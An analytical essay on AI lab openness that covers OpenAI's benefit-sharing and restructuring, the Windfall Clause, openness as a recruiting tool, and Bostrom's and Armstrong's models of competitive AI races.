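Most people want what AI can do for them and have no use for the means of building it. A farmer who wants to know when to plant can't use training code, and even a leading model's weights are of little use to her without expensive computers to run them. Altman wrote in his 2025 letter that making OpenAI's services available to everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions. On this view, a lab that published everything and ran no service would mostly help organisations that are already rich. Benefits shared as money can reach even people who never use AI, such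 as somebody who has lost a job to it.

If Sutskever was right about the danger, sharing benefits but not methods would give the public most of what it wants from openness without giving unscrupulous developers anything to build from.

The argument is right about what most people can use directly, but it leaves out many people who benefit from methods they never see. Few people can read the Linux source code, yet billions use phones that run on it. A company that obtains Heron's weights can offer the farmer a cheaper service, or one in her own language that Heron's lab didn't think was worth making.

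The argument also assumes that the lab will share generously, but Sutskever's sentence is loose enough to fit very different plans for sharing benefits. In the same letter, Altman recalled that many people around OpenAI in its early days thought AI should be "in the hands of a few trusted people". They could imagine an oracle that told scientists and presidents what to do. A lab could have kept such an oracle to itself, published its cures for diseases, and still said that everyone was enjoying the fruits of AI. By 2025, Altman wanted to put the tools in everyone's hands and "open source very capable models".

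### What people give up when they get only the benefits

People who depend on a lab for access to its models can lose it even if the lab wants to share them with everyone, because a government may restrict them. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the broad release of GPT-5.6 because the White House wanted only a small group of government-approved partners to have it at first, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026). Anthropic's latest models were unavailable in international markets until US officials lifted an export control on them.

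Defenders of closed models can reply that the power to withdraw access is the reason for keeping them closed. A lab can cut off a customer who is planning an attack only if it can cut off any customer, including a hospital. Defenders can also point out that these interruptions ended and that several companies offer similar models, which makes it easier to switch and harder for any one company to overcharge. But switching doesn't help much if the alternatives are all subject to the same government, so users outside the United States have the most reason to want a model they can keep.

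People also depend on suppliers for other essentials. An electricity company shares the benefits of electricity even though it doesn't teach its customers to build power stations. But regulators commonly limit what electricity companies charge and require them to serve everyone in their area, while AI companies still mostly choose their own customers and prices. Similar rules for AI companies would address much of the worry about dependence without requiring them to publish model weights.

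It is less clear how users could check what they are getting. They can verify a mathematical proof for themselves, but not medical advice from a model whose workings they can't examine. A lab could let independent auditors inspect Heron, which would mean sharing methods with a few trusted people. That helps if the auditors are competent and free to publish what they find, although everyone else still has to rely on their findings.

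A company that shares only the benefits of its research also decides what counts as a benefit. Altman described ChatGPT as one of the most direct ways OpenAI could imagine to fulfil its mission. That may be true, but OpenAI also sells ChatGPT. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that OpenAI's charitable arm might favour programmes that retrain unemployed people to use ChatGPT, and might avoid funding safety research that could find faults in OpenAI's own models. The group had no evidence that this had happened. Its point was that someone who profits from one kind of help is badly placed to judge whether people need that kind.

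The natural remedy would be to give the public a say. Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted its users to make decisions about ChatGPT's behaviour within broad boundaries, but the company still sets those boundaries. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained firmer commitments in 2025, when they made 20 demands before agreeing not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. On safety and security, the directors of the business must now consider only the charitable mission, and a committee of the nonprofit can stop a model's release. On most other questions, including lobbying, the directors may weigh the mission against shareholders' interests. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the business.

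### OpenAI's profit cap

Money is the easiest benefit to measure, and OpenAI once had a precise rule for sharing it. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, because donors were not going to provide the billions of dollars it needed. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

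An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits was $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. With a cap this high, the nonprofit would receive nothing from the rule unless OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. The cap was meant for a world in which OpenAI had built AGI and was earning more than any company ever had. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe its investors and staff.

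OpenAI negotiated the caps privately with each investor, so outsiders never knew all of them. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 200 times within four years and 600 times within ten. If the reports were right, an investor whose gains grew by less than 20% a year would fall further below the cap every year.

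In May 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would drop the cap. He explained that it had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world of many great AGI companies. This is partly plausible, since competition should hold down each company's profits and keep them all below a very high cap. But then the cap would cost investors nothing, and they would have little reason to object to it. Presumably some of them thought they might reach it. Altman also said that he wanted a normal, simpler structure in which everyone has stock. This reason is more plausible, because OpenAI needed to raise hundreds of billions of dollars.

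### The Foundation's stake

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its right to profits above the caps. In return it got 26% of the business, a stake then worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and investors and current and former employees held the other 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later at a set price. If OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation gets additional shares, with more shares for a larger rise.

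It is hard to tell whether this was a good exchange, because OpenAI had disclosed neither the caps nor the full terms of the warrant when Not For Private Gain tried to assess it. For illustration, suppose the caps totaled $1 trillion, leaving aside the stake of about 2% that the nonprofit reportedly held already. If OpenAI eventually paid its owners $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rule, while a 26% stake would bring the Foundation $260 billion. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old rule, while the Foundation would get $2.6 trillion plus whatever the warrant added. Without counting the warrant, the old rule is better for the nonprofit once the total passes about $1.35 trillion.

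So compared with its old rights, the Foundation is better off if OpenAI does very well, but probably much worse off if it does astonishingly well. Sutskever and Brockman had the second case in mind, where a company builds AGI and the question is who gets the benefits. The warrant restores part of what the nonprofit gave up, but Not For Private Gain thought the stake and the warrant together were unlikely to match the value of the old rights.

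The group also disliked the incentive the warrant creates. OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion in October 2025, so a tenfold rise would make it worth around $5 trillion. A foundation that stands to gain from such a rise has a reason to prefer speed, yet its safety committee is supposed to stop releases that are too risky. Any large shareholding creates some of this conflict, and the warrant adds to it.

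Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, presented the arrangement more favourably in *Built to benefit everyone*, emphasising that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". This is an advantage over the cap, which might have paid nothing for decades. He announced that the Foundation would start by committing $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI. OpenAI did not say when it would spend the money.

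A tax filing has since shown how much the Foundation owns, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, presumably the warrant. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it owned at year's end.

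That comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation had held its new stake for only two months. It has since become more active, approving $1 billion in grants and paying out several hundred million dollars in the eight months to December 2026, according to a short Chinese news item, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. That $1 billion is only 0.6% of the Foundation's $167 billion in assets. Much of the wealth exists on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted, so the Foundation would have to sell shares to spend it quickly, and each sale would reduce its stake in the business. Orson Aguilar, who helps to lead a coalition of nonprofits watching OpenAI, asked the Chronicle whether the organization was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

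Brockman's promise to share "all the benefits" no longer holds in its original form. When he wrote to Wired, OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shareholders and, as Altman later recalled, no thought of products or a business model. After the restructuring, owners other than the Foundation held 74% of the business, so most of the profits will go to them. The Foundation's share, about a quarter of a very large company, is still far more than most companies give to charity.

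### The Windfall Clause

OpenAI could remove its cap because the promise was largely its own to change. It had warned in 2019 that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a promise that would be harder to revise. An AI company would sign a contract with the organisation that distributes the money, agreeing to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous. The company would then owe the donation to an outside party. OpenAI helped to fund the work, and the lead author gave an OpenAI email address.

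"The Windfall Clause" defines a windfall by comparing a company's yearly profit with world output that year, and suggests a threshold of 1%. The company's obligation to share its profit works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice. The paper's example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when forecasts put world output at $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | What the company gives in 2060 |
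|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% | 0% | Nothing on the first $268 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing, because its profit is only 1.8% of world output |

The total is $488.12 billion, slightly under a tenth of the company's profit. The rates rise in steps, but each applies only to the profit within its bracket, so a company always keeps more by earning more. The 1% rate is there so the company and the distributor can get used to the arrangement while little money is involved. It also makes it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

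Like OpenAI's cap, the clause would not affect ordinary profits, and almost no company would owe anything under it today. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output, which falls in the first slice. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm O'Keefe and colleagues could place in the second, and they found none in history that would have reached the third.

A company's directors might agree to this because it costs so little in advance. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, estimates the cost for a company that in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning that $5 trillion by 2060 and would then owe $488.12 billion every year for ever. If each year of delay makes a payment worth 10% less, all the payments together are worth about $4.9 trillion in 2060 and $64.9 billion in 2019. With a 1% chance of having to pay, the expected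 cost in 2019 is $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year.

The expected cost is low only because the company is unlikely to succeed. If its chance were 10%, the expected cost would be $6.5 billion, and the company would have fewer years to wait before paying. OpenAI was worth about $852 billion by July 2026, according to The American Bazaar, so signing would be a much more serious decision for it now than it was in 2019. The companies most likely to earn a windfall have the most to lose by promising to give it away, so the best time to ask was before anyone could tell which companies those were.

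O'Keefe and colleagues considered whether governments should tax the money instead. They agreed that taxation might be better overall, and suggested that the clause could require less from a company that already paid heavy taxes. But one company can agree to a clause without the political majority that a large tax reform needs. Governments also spend tax revenue mainly on their own citizens, and AI could put people out of work in countries that have no AI companies to tax.

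They were less confident about evasion. A company could shift its profits to a subsidiary or find a gap in the contract, and careful drafting would prevent only some of this. They admitted that the clause alone probably wouldn't be enough against a company that deliberately broke its word. By the time payment was due, such a company would be earning more than 1% of the world's output, and a charity would be trying to collect from it in court.

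### Who counts as everyone

Sutskever's email said that "everyone" should benefit, and OpenAI's mission refers to all of humanity, but a scheme for sharing money has to specify who receives it. The academic paper *Democratising AI* (2023) gives several reasons to spread AI's profits, and they favor different recipients. One is to keep the gap between leading and lagging countries from widening, which would mean sending money to the lagging countries. Another is to help people who lose their jobs, many of whom may live in rich countries.

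The paper also argues that AI companies owe something to the people whose work their systems learned from, since the training data of generative AI took centuries of human effort to produce. If so, part of the money is payment, not a gift, and the company has much less claim to decide who gets it. According to the paper, it is an open question how to calculate such a payment when a model goes on earning money long after its training.

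O'Keefe and colleagues thought a global scheme was the sensible starting point, because many of the problems are global. They pointed out that poor countries have often developed by offering cheap labour, and that AI could make this impossible. But they left open whether to give each country an equal share, divide the money by population, or put the poorest first. They wanted the public to have some control over the answer, and suggested that people might elect some of those who distribute the money or be able to challenge them in court.

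The proposal OpenAI was discussing in 2026 was narrower. The American Bazaar, citing the Financial Times, reported in July that the company was in early talks about giving the US government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion. Other leading American AI companies would contribute similar stakes to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Altman argued that this would help Americans share in the gains from AI, whether or not they own stocks. It was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would join, and Congress would probably have to approve the plan.

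OpenAI's 5% comes to roughly $125 for each of about 340 million Americans, and a fund that paid out only its yearly earnings would give each of them a few dollars a year. The sum would grow if AI companies became far more valuable, so the fund works partly as insurance against a future in which their owners have most of the money. The fund would also make the government a shareholder in companies whose releases it had just been restricting. People outside the United States, including the farmers in Kenya and India whom OpenAI had cited as beneficiaries, would get no dividend.

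## Openness as a way to recruit researchers

Sutskever gave only one reason for openness in his email. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Seven weeks later he told Musk why recruitment mattered: "Powerful ideas are produced by top people." He believed that the main obstacle to AI was a lack of ideas, so a lab needed the few people likely to have them. This is in tension with his worry about publishing, because a lab that publishes to attract such people also gives their ideas to its competitors.

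### Why researchers want to publish

Suppose a young researcher at Heron's lab finds a way to halve the cost of training a model. If she publishes it under her own name, every other lab learns how good she is, and she can ask for a raise or leave. If the lab keeps it secret, only her managers know how good she is. She should therefore be willing to accept a lower salary from a lab that lets her publish, or that lab can pay the usual salary and choose from better applicants.

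Bostrom calls this the skill-signalling motive and compares it to programmers writing free software partly to show what they can do. He thought it was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who gain the most from demonstrating their abilities. A lab that wants to hire them has a reason to be open even if it doesn't care about scientific progress or the public. It has to give up trade secrecy, but it can still patent what its staff publish.

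Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, described the same motive from an employer's perspective in November 2016. He told Business Insider that a scientist's career depends on intellectual impact, so if you hire people and forbid them to talk about their work, "you basically ruin their career". His laboratory required its researchers to publish.

Researchers may also enjoy belonging to a scientific community, whether or not it helps their careers. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern tested whether they accept lower pay for this. He looked at firms that let researchers pursue and publish their own research. He reasoned that if researchers like the freedom, these firms can pay them less. But publishing may also give a firm earlier access to discoveries it can sell, and the firm might share some of that gain as higher pay.

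Comparing average wages at open and secretive firms would not show whether scientists accept lower pay for openness, because open firms may hire better scientists. For example, a strong biologist might have offers of $100,000 from a secretive firm and $90,000 from an open one, while a weaker biologist has only a $70,000 offer from a secretive firm. The open firm's offer is $5,000 above the secretive firms' average of $85,000, but the strong biologist would earn $10,000 less by choosing the open firm.

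Stern got around this by comparing job offers made to the same person, using a group of postdoctoral biologists who each had several. The offers with more scientific freedom paid less, even when he left out academic jobs. An earlier draft of his paper put the discount at about 25%. The result disappeared when he didn't limit the comparison to offers made to the same person, so it depends on his assumption that employers judged each biologist's ability in much the same way. His measure also combines the freedom to publish with the freedom to choose a topic, and AI researchers may value the two differently.

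### OpenAI's first offers

Recruitment shaped OpenAI's announcement from the first drafts. In November 2015, Brockman told Musk that the message should appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Musk suggested a short version to win over the public and a longer one for recruiting. On 8 December he wrote to Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent" and that he wasn't sure Brockman fully understood this. That seems unfair, since Brockman's earlier message had already mentioned hiring.

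The drafts Musk and Altman exchanged that day both included the warning that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". In the version OpenAI published three days later, that sentence describes the work as "difficult" and doesn't mention pay.

On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would give everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day, and that its people had been cornering recruits at the conference in Montreal. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each founding member's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

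Brockman set out the state of the competition for Musk on 21 February 2016:

| Who | Employer | Yearly pay or offer |
|---|---|---|
| Founding team | OpenAI | $275,000, plus 0.25% of Y Combinator stock |
| New recruits | OpenAI | $175,000, plus a bonus of about $125,000 that depended on performance |
| John Schulman | DeepMind | Offer of $250,000 in total, which he thought he could raise to $300,000 |
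| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook | Verbal offer of about $1.25 million |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google | $165,000, plus $600,000 in stock |
| Unnamed candidates | Apple | $550,000, presumably plus stock |

Schulman and Zaremba had already joined OpenAI, so Zaremba had apparently turned down several times his salary. Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut. Brockman wrote that money was not Goodfellow's main concern, though he wanted to be sure he could afford a house near San Francisco. Musk told Brockman to offer more, because OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

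These figures probably exaggerate how much researchers gave up to join OpenAI. Brockman valued 0.12% of Y Combinator stock at $125,000, which would make the founders' stock worth about $260,000, although he admitted it was hard to value. OpenAI also paid its star researchers far more than its standard offer. Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, found in a tax filing that, including signing bonuses, it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016 and Goodfellow more than $800,000, although Goodfellow only started in March. So Goodfellow earned at least as much in his first ten months at OpenAI as he had in a year at Google. Still, Google might have paid more to keep him, and Sutskever said that he and others had turned down offers worth multiples of what they accepted.

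It is less clear how much of this sacrifice was for the sake of openness. According to Metz, OpenAI told recruits that it would share much of its work and avoid creating technology that could endanger people. Recruits also wanted to work with one another. On launch day, Altman reported them as saying that DeepMind's offers didn't have "do the right thing" on their side, a phrase that could refer to openness, safety or OpenAI's lack of shareholders.

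DeepMind, Google and Facebook also let their researchers publish, and Facebook required it, whereas OpenAI only strongly encouraged it. Openness therefore can't have given OpenAI much of an advantage over them. More likely, a new lab with less money had to offer researchers at least as much freedom as they already had.

### Apple's years of secrecy

Apple offered researchers less openness. Academics told Bloomberg in October 2015 that its AI staff went to conferences without presenting papers and did not name their employer unless someone asked. New recruits could not announce their jobs online, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple's artificial intelligence work is being hurt by its extreme secrecy* (2015). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that "the really strong people don't want to go into a closed environment". He became an adviser to OpenAI less than two months later.

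Brockman's February email supports this. He wrote that Apple was "a bit desperate" and was offering $550,000 in cash, but that he didn't think "anyone good" was accepting. The offer was twice the cash salary of OpenAI's founding team. Brockman was recruiting against Apple and may have been repeating gossip, but his account of a secretive employer paying extra and still struggling to hire is what Stern's study would lead one to expect.

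Apple gave in that December. Its director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, announced at the field's main conference that staff could publish, and said the aim was to attract and keep talent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016). The first paper, by Ashish Shrivastava and colleagues, appeared within weeks and described a way to train image recognition on computer-generated pictures. Reisinger (2016) pointed out in *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper* that Apple did not explain how it would choose what to publish.

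Apple is the clearest case of a company becoming more open to recruit researchers, the reason Sutskever gave. It also shows that recruiting requires little openness, because researchers need some published work with their names on it but don't need their employer to release everything it knows, or any of its products.

### Whether closed labs can now hire

In 2025 the team that built Apple's AI models wanted to release several of them as open source. The journalists Tilley and Ma report that this would have shown the team's progress and brought in help from outside researchers. It would also have revealed how much worse the models became when Apple shrank them to fit on an iPhone. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, refused.

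Ruoming Pang, who led the team, left for Meta that July. MacRumors' *Apple's Real AI Crisis Isn't Siri, But the Talent It's Losing* (2025) put his pay package at $200 million and counted about a dozen departures from Apple's AI staff since January. Federighi's refusal may have annoyed Pang, but the pay alone would explain his move. KrASIA reported that Apple's secrecy had kept outsiders from noticing most of its AI talent, but Meta still found Pang.

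Offers of this size weaken the case for openness as a recruiting tool. A researcher who values publishing at $100,000 a year will turn down a secretive lab that pays $50,000 more, but probably not one that pays several million more. But few people get such offers, and those who do are already well known. Bostrom's argument applied mainly to young researchers who have not yet built a reputation, and reports about stars are weak evidence about young researchers.

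Google DeepMind is a better test, because it became more secretive while competing for staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and could delay sensitive ones for six months. One researcher told the newspaper that being unable to publish was "a career killer", and some researchers had left for that reason, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

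DeepMind's hiring has since become much weaker. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from Zeki, a data company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people in these jobs for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. In 2022–23 it made 49% of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

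The timing alone doesn't prove much. Staff gave Nolan other reasons for leaving, including large cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* adds that researchers couldn't get enough of Google's own AI chips, some of which Google was selling to Anthropic. DeepMind had also moved many researchers from open-ended science to work on its commercial model, Gemini. In Stern's terms, those researchers lost the freedom to choose their topics as well as some of the freedom to publish, and the data aren't enough to separate the effects of the two losses.

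Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret, yet in 2025 Anthropic was hiring 22 people for each one it lost, and OpenAI 5.7. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022. Both companies still publish some research, so a person who moves there may gain a little freedom to publish in certain fields. But the researchers who left DeepMind for these two closed labs probably wanted something else more.

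Some researchers may care more about making discoveries than publishing them. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, moved to Anthropic in June 2026. A journalist who had interviewed him many times wrote in Fortune (2026) that Jumper probably thought the scientific opportunity there was better. This is a guess about one man, and he hardly needs more papers to establish his reputation.

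The main change since 2015 is probably that researchers have fewer open labs to choose from. In 2015, someone who disliked Apple's secrecy could join Google, Facebook or OpenAI and publish. A secretive lab loses good applicants only if its rivals offer something better, so each leading lab that closes makes it easier for the next to do the same. Sutskever was right that openness would stop being necessary for recruitment. He had connected becoming less open with getting closer to AI, but recruits' pressure for openness could have faded for these other reasons even if AI had been no nearer.

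Staff can still resent secrecy for reasons unrelated to their careers. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November that employees at DeepMind in London were frustrated by legally binding limits on what they could say. They wanted to speak publicly about AI, so permission to publish more technical papers would not satisfy them.

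### Whether OpenAI misled its recruits and donors

If OpenAI used openness partly to attract people, and its founders expected to end it, some of those people may have given up money for something OpenAI did not intend to keep providing. Asking staff to promise to ignore counteroffers makes this look worse, because OpenAI itself had committed only to encouraging publication.

But an employer can use a policy to recruit and still believe in it. A company that offers long parental leave to attract parents isn't deceiving them, even if it would offer less if hiring were easier. In 2016, Brockman and Sutskever could have sincerely thought that sharing research was good for the world and also been glad that it helped them hire. The recruits would have a complaint if OpenAI had led them to believe that the policy was permanent.

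OpenAI did warn people that it might withhold some of its work. Karpathy, one of the founding recruits, said the month OpenAI launched that the staff didn't have to share everything, and Brockman allowed for withholding dangerous technology in his answer to Wired in March 2016. Altman also planned to mention the board's control over dangerous releases in the researchers' contracts, but the emails don't show whether he did. The launch post gave recruits no such warning.

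The public explanations also left out the recruiting motive, which affects when people would expect a lab to stop publishing. If they hear only that it will publish until its work becomes dangerous, they will expect it to stop when the danger appears, not when it can hire without publishing, which could be much sooner. Sutskever gave his co-founders both reasons, while Brockman's answer to Wired mentioned only what would benefit the world.

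Researchers benefited from openness while it lasted, because each year at OpenAI that produced papers improved their reputations, and they could leave if the policy changed. Goodfellow returned to Google after 11 months, and Karpathy went to Tesla. Donors were in a weaker position because they could not take their money back. OpenAI says it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. Musk, who later sued, has little basis for complaining about the recruiting motive, since he had called attracting talent the whole point of the announcement and answered "Yup" to Sutskever's email. The surviving emails don't show that the other outside donors knew of this motive.

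OpenAI's 2024 post argued that Musk had always understood that the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI, but its main text left out the recruitment clause. The clause would have supported this argument, because in it OpenAI's research director told Musk that full openness was a temporary strategy. But it would also have shown readers that the director once considered sharing everything "definitely the right strategy", and that his stated reason was hiring.

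## Whether openness spreads power or speeds a race

OpenAI's founders also had a political reason to favour openness. They feared that a single company would own AI, namely Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. When Altman first suggested the laboratory to Musk in May 2015, he wrote that if people were going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk told Levy, in a remark Bostrom quotes, that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no small group would have powers that everyone else lacked.

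Musk wanted to distribute AI widely, while Altman wanted to build it before Google did. Many critics of openness worry about such a race. They argue that publishing helps a lab's rivals catch up, and that a lab with rivals close behind is under too much pressure to be careful.

| | Openness prevents a monopoly | Openness speeds a race |
|---|---|---|
| What publishing does | Weaker labs catch up, so nobody gets far ahead | The same |
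| What a lab would do with a big lead | Use it to dominate everyone else | Use it to slow down and make its AI safe |
| What close rivals do to a lab | Limit its power | Push it to skip safety work |
| The worst outcome | A few people control the future | Nobody controls the AI |

Both sides agree on the top row but disagree about whether a big lead is a threat or a safety margin. The answer depends on who has the lead and how much work safety takes. A person can believe both arguments, since the leading lab might be very careful about accidents and still keep the power for itself.

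### Bostrom's long-term analysis

In the second half of his 2017 paper, Bostrom considered how openness, by which he mostly meant publishing code and research promptly, would affect two problems. The control problem is how to build an AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control such an AI to use it for the common good.

In the near term, he thought that "pretty much any form of increased openness is desirable". Copying software costs almost nothing, so sharing it lets more people use it. In the longer term, a law that forced companies to share might reduce research, because companies invest partly in the hope of monopoly profits. But he guessed that a lab choosing to be more open would speed up progress, especially if it worked on theory. Faster progress would probably be good on balance. Self-driving cars, for instance, could prevent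 many of the 1.2 million road deaths a year.

His long-term analysis also begins with openness speeding up progress. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if superintelligence could greatly extend life, even a short delay would mean that many people died before they could benefit. But faster progress would leave less time to solve the control problem. Safety researchers already share most of their work, so extra openness would speed them up less than it would everyone else. On the other hand, an earlier superintelligence might prevent a nuclear war or an engineered plague. He thought all these effects were fairly weak, because a little more openness would not change the speed of progress much.

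He gave more weight to how close the race would be. Suppose the leading lab has a working AI and needs six more months to build and test its controls. If a rival is three months behind, the leader can finish this work only by giving up its lead, perhaps to somebody less careful. The same problem arises if the controls make the AI much slower. A lab far ahead could put up with a slow, safe AI for a while and use the time to negotiate a worldwide agreement. As more labs get close to the front, at least one is more likely to go ahead without adequate controls, and it becomes harder for them all to agree not to.

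A close race makes it less likely that a small group will capture the future, and Bostrom counted this in favour of openness. But it also reduces the chance of a "singleton", his term for a world with a single decision-making body at the top, which could be anything from a tyranny to a democratic world government. He thought the world might need one. If it became cheap to engineer a devastating microbe and very expensive to defend against it, somebody in a world of many independent powers would eventually release such a microbe. So a person could oppose rule by a few and still worry about spreading power too widely.

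He was also sceptical that many AIs would keep one another in check, as OpenAI's founders hoped. Labs that build on the same published code may all build AIs with the same flaw.

Who gains from openness depends on what is scarce. If everyone has the same algorithms but computing power is scarce, influence goes to governments and companies that are already rich. If the last missing piece is a clever idea, openness helps small groups, because any of them could add that idea to what everyone else has published.

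Openness also lets outsiders help. Bostrom suspected that people fool themselves more easily about whether their AI is safe than about whether it works, which they can test. Outside critics would therefore help most with safety. But they could give much of that help if a lab shared its safety methods and plans but not its code.

His verdict on the long term depends on whose welfare counts. If someone cares mainly about people alive today, the most important effect of openness is that it speeds up development, which counts in its favour. For someone who gives future generations equal weight, a delay of a few years hardly matters compared with extinction, which would prevent those generations from existing. The most important effect is then that the leader loses the ability to pause, which counts against publishing science and code. On either view he favoured openness about safety methods,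 and he generally welcomed openness about goals. He called all of these conclusions "tentative and preliminary".

The answer also depends on timing. If superintelligence is far off, whatever a lab publishes today will have spread anyway by the time it matters, so the lab could publish now and close later, as Sutskever planned. But Bostrom pointed out that a lab that keeps the option of closing gives up one of the main reasons for being open, because its rivals and the public can't rely on it to share once AI becomes powerful. This is a serious problem for OpenAI, whose founders cited the danger of monopoly while privately planning to become less open as they got closer to building AI.

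A binding promise to share the benefits might even ease the race, because rivals who knew they would share fully after losing would have less reason to put speed before safety. Bostrom suggested that labs could own stock in one another for this purpose.

### A model of the race

Bostrom had already worked on the effect of close competition with two colleagues. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race in which teams can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. It uses these quantities:

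- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (completely safe).
- *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.
- µ (the Greek letter mu) measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

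The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. The winner's safety level depends on what the teams know, and can't go above 1:

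| What each team knows | The winner's safety level |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | µ ÷ (*e* × *n*) |
| Only its own capability | *c* ÷ (*e* × *n* − *e* + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | The winner's lead in capability ÷ *e* |

Suppose Heron's lab has one rival, enmity is 1 and µ is 2. Heron's lab has a capability of 1.6 and the rival has 1.2.

If neither lab knows any of this, both choose complete safety. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a lab's chance of winning by 0.005. But it would also add 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the lab would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of winning safely by 0.005. The two effects cancel, so the lab gains nothing by cutting safety.

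If each lab knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. Heron's lab chooses 0.8 and wins, with a 20% chance of disaster.

If both capabilities are public, Heron's lab has to defend a lead of 0.4. At a safety level of 0.5 it would score 1.1, and the rival could beat it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1. The rival would do so, because at full enmity it prefers even a small chance of success to losing. Heron's lab therefore cuts its safety to 0.4, so that the rival can't overtake it even by dropping every precaution, and the chance of disaster becomes 60%.

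Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity halved to 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| µ halved to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that teams were always safest when they knew no one's capability, including their own. Knowing everyone's capability is usually the most dangerous, although it can be safer than teams knowing only their own when both µ and enmity are low. Adding more teams usually increases the danger too.

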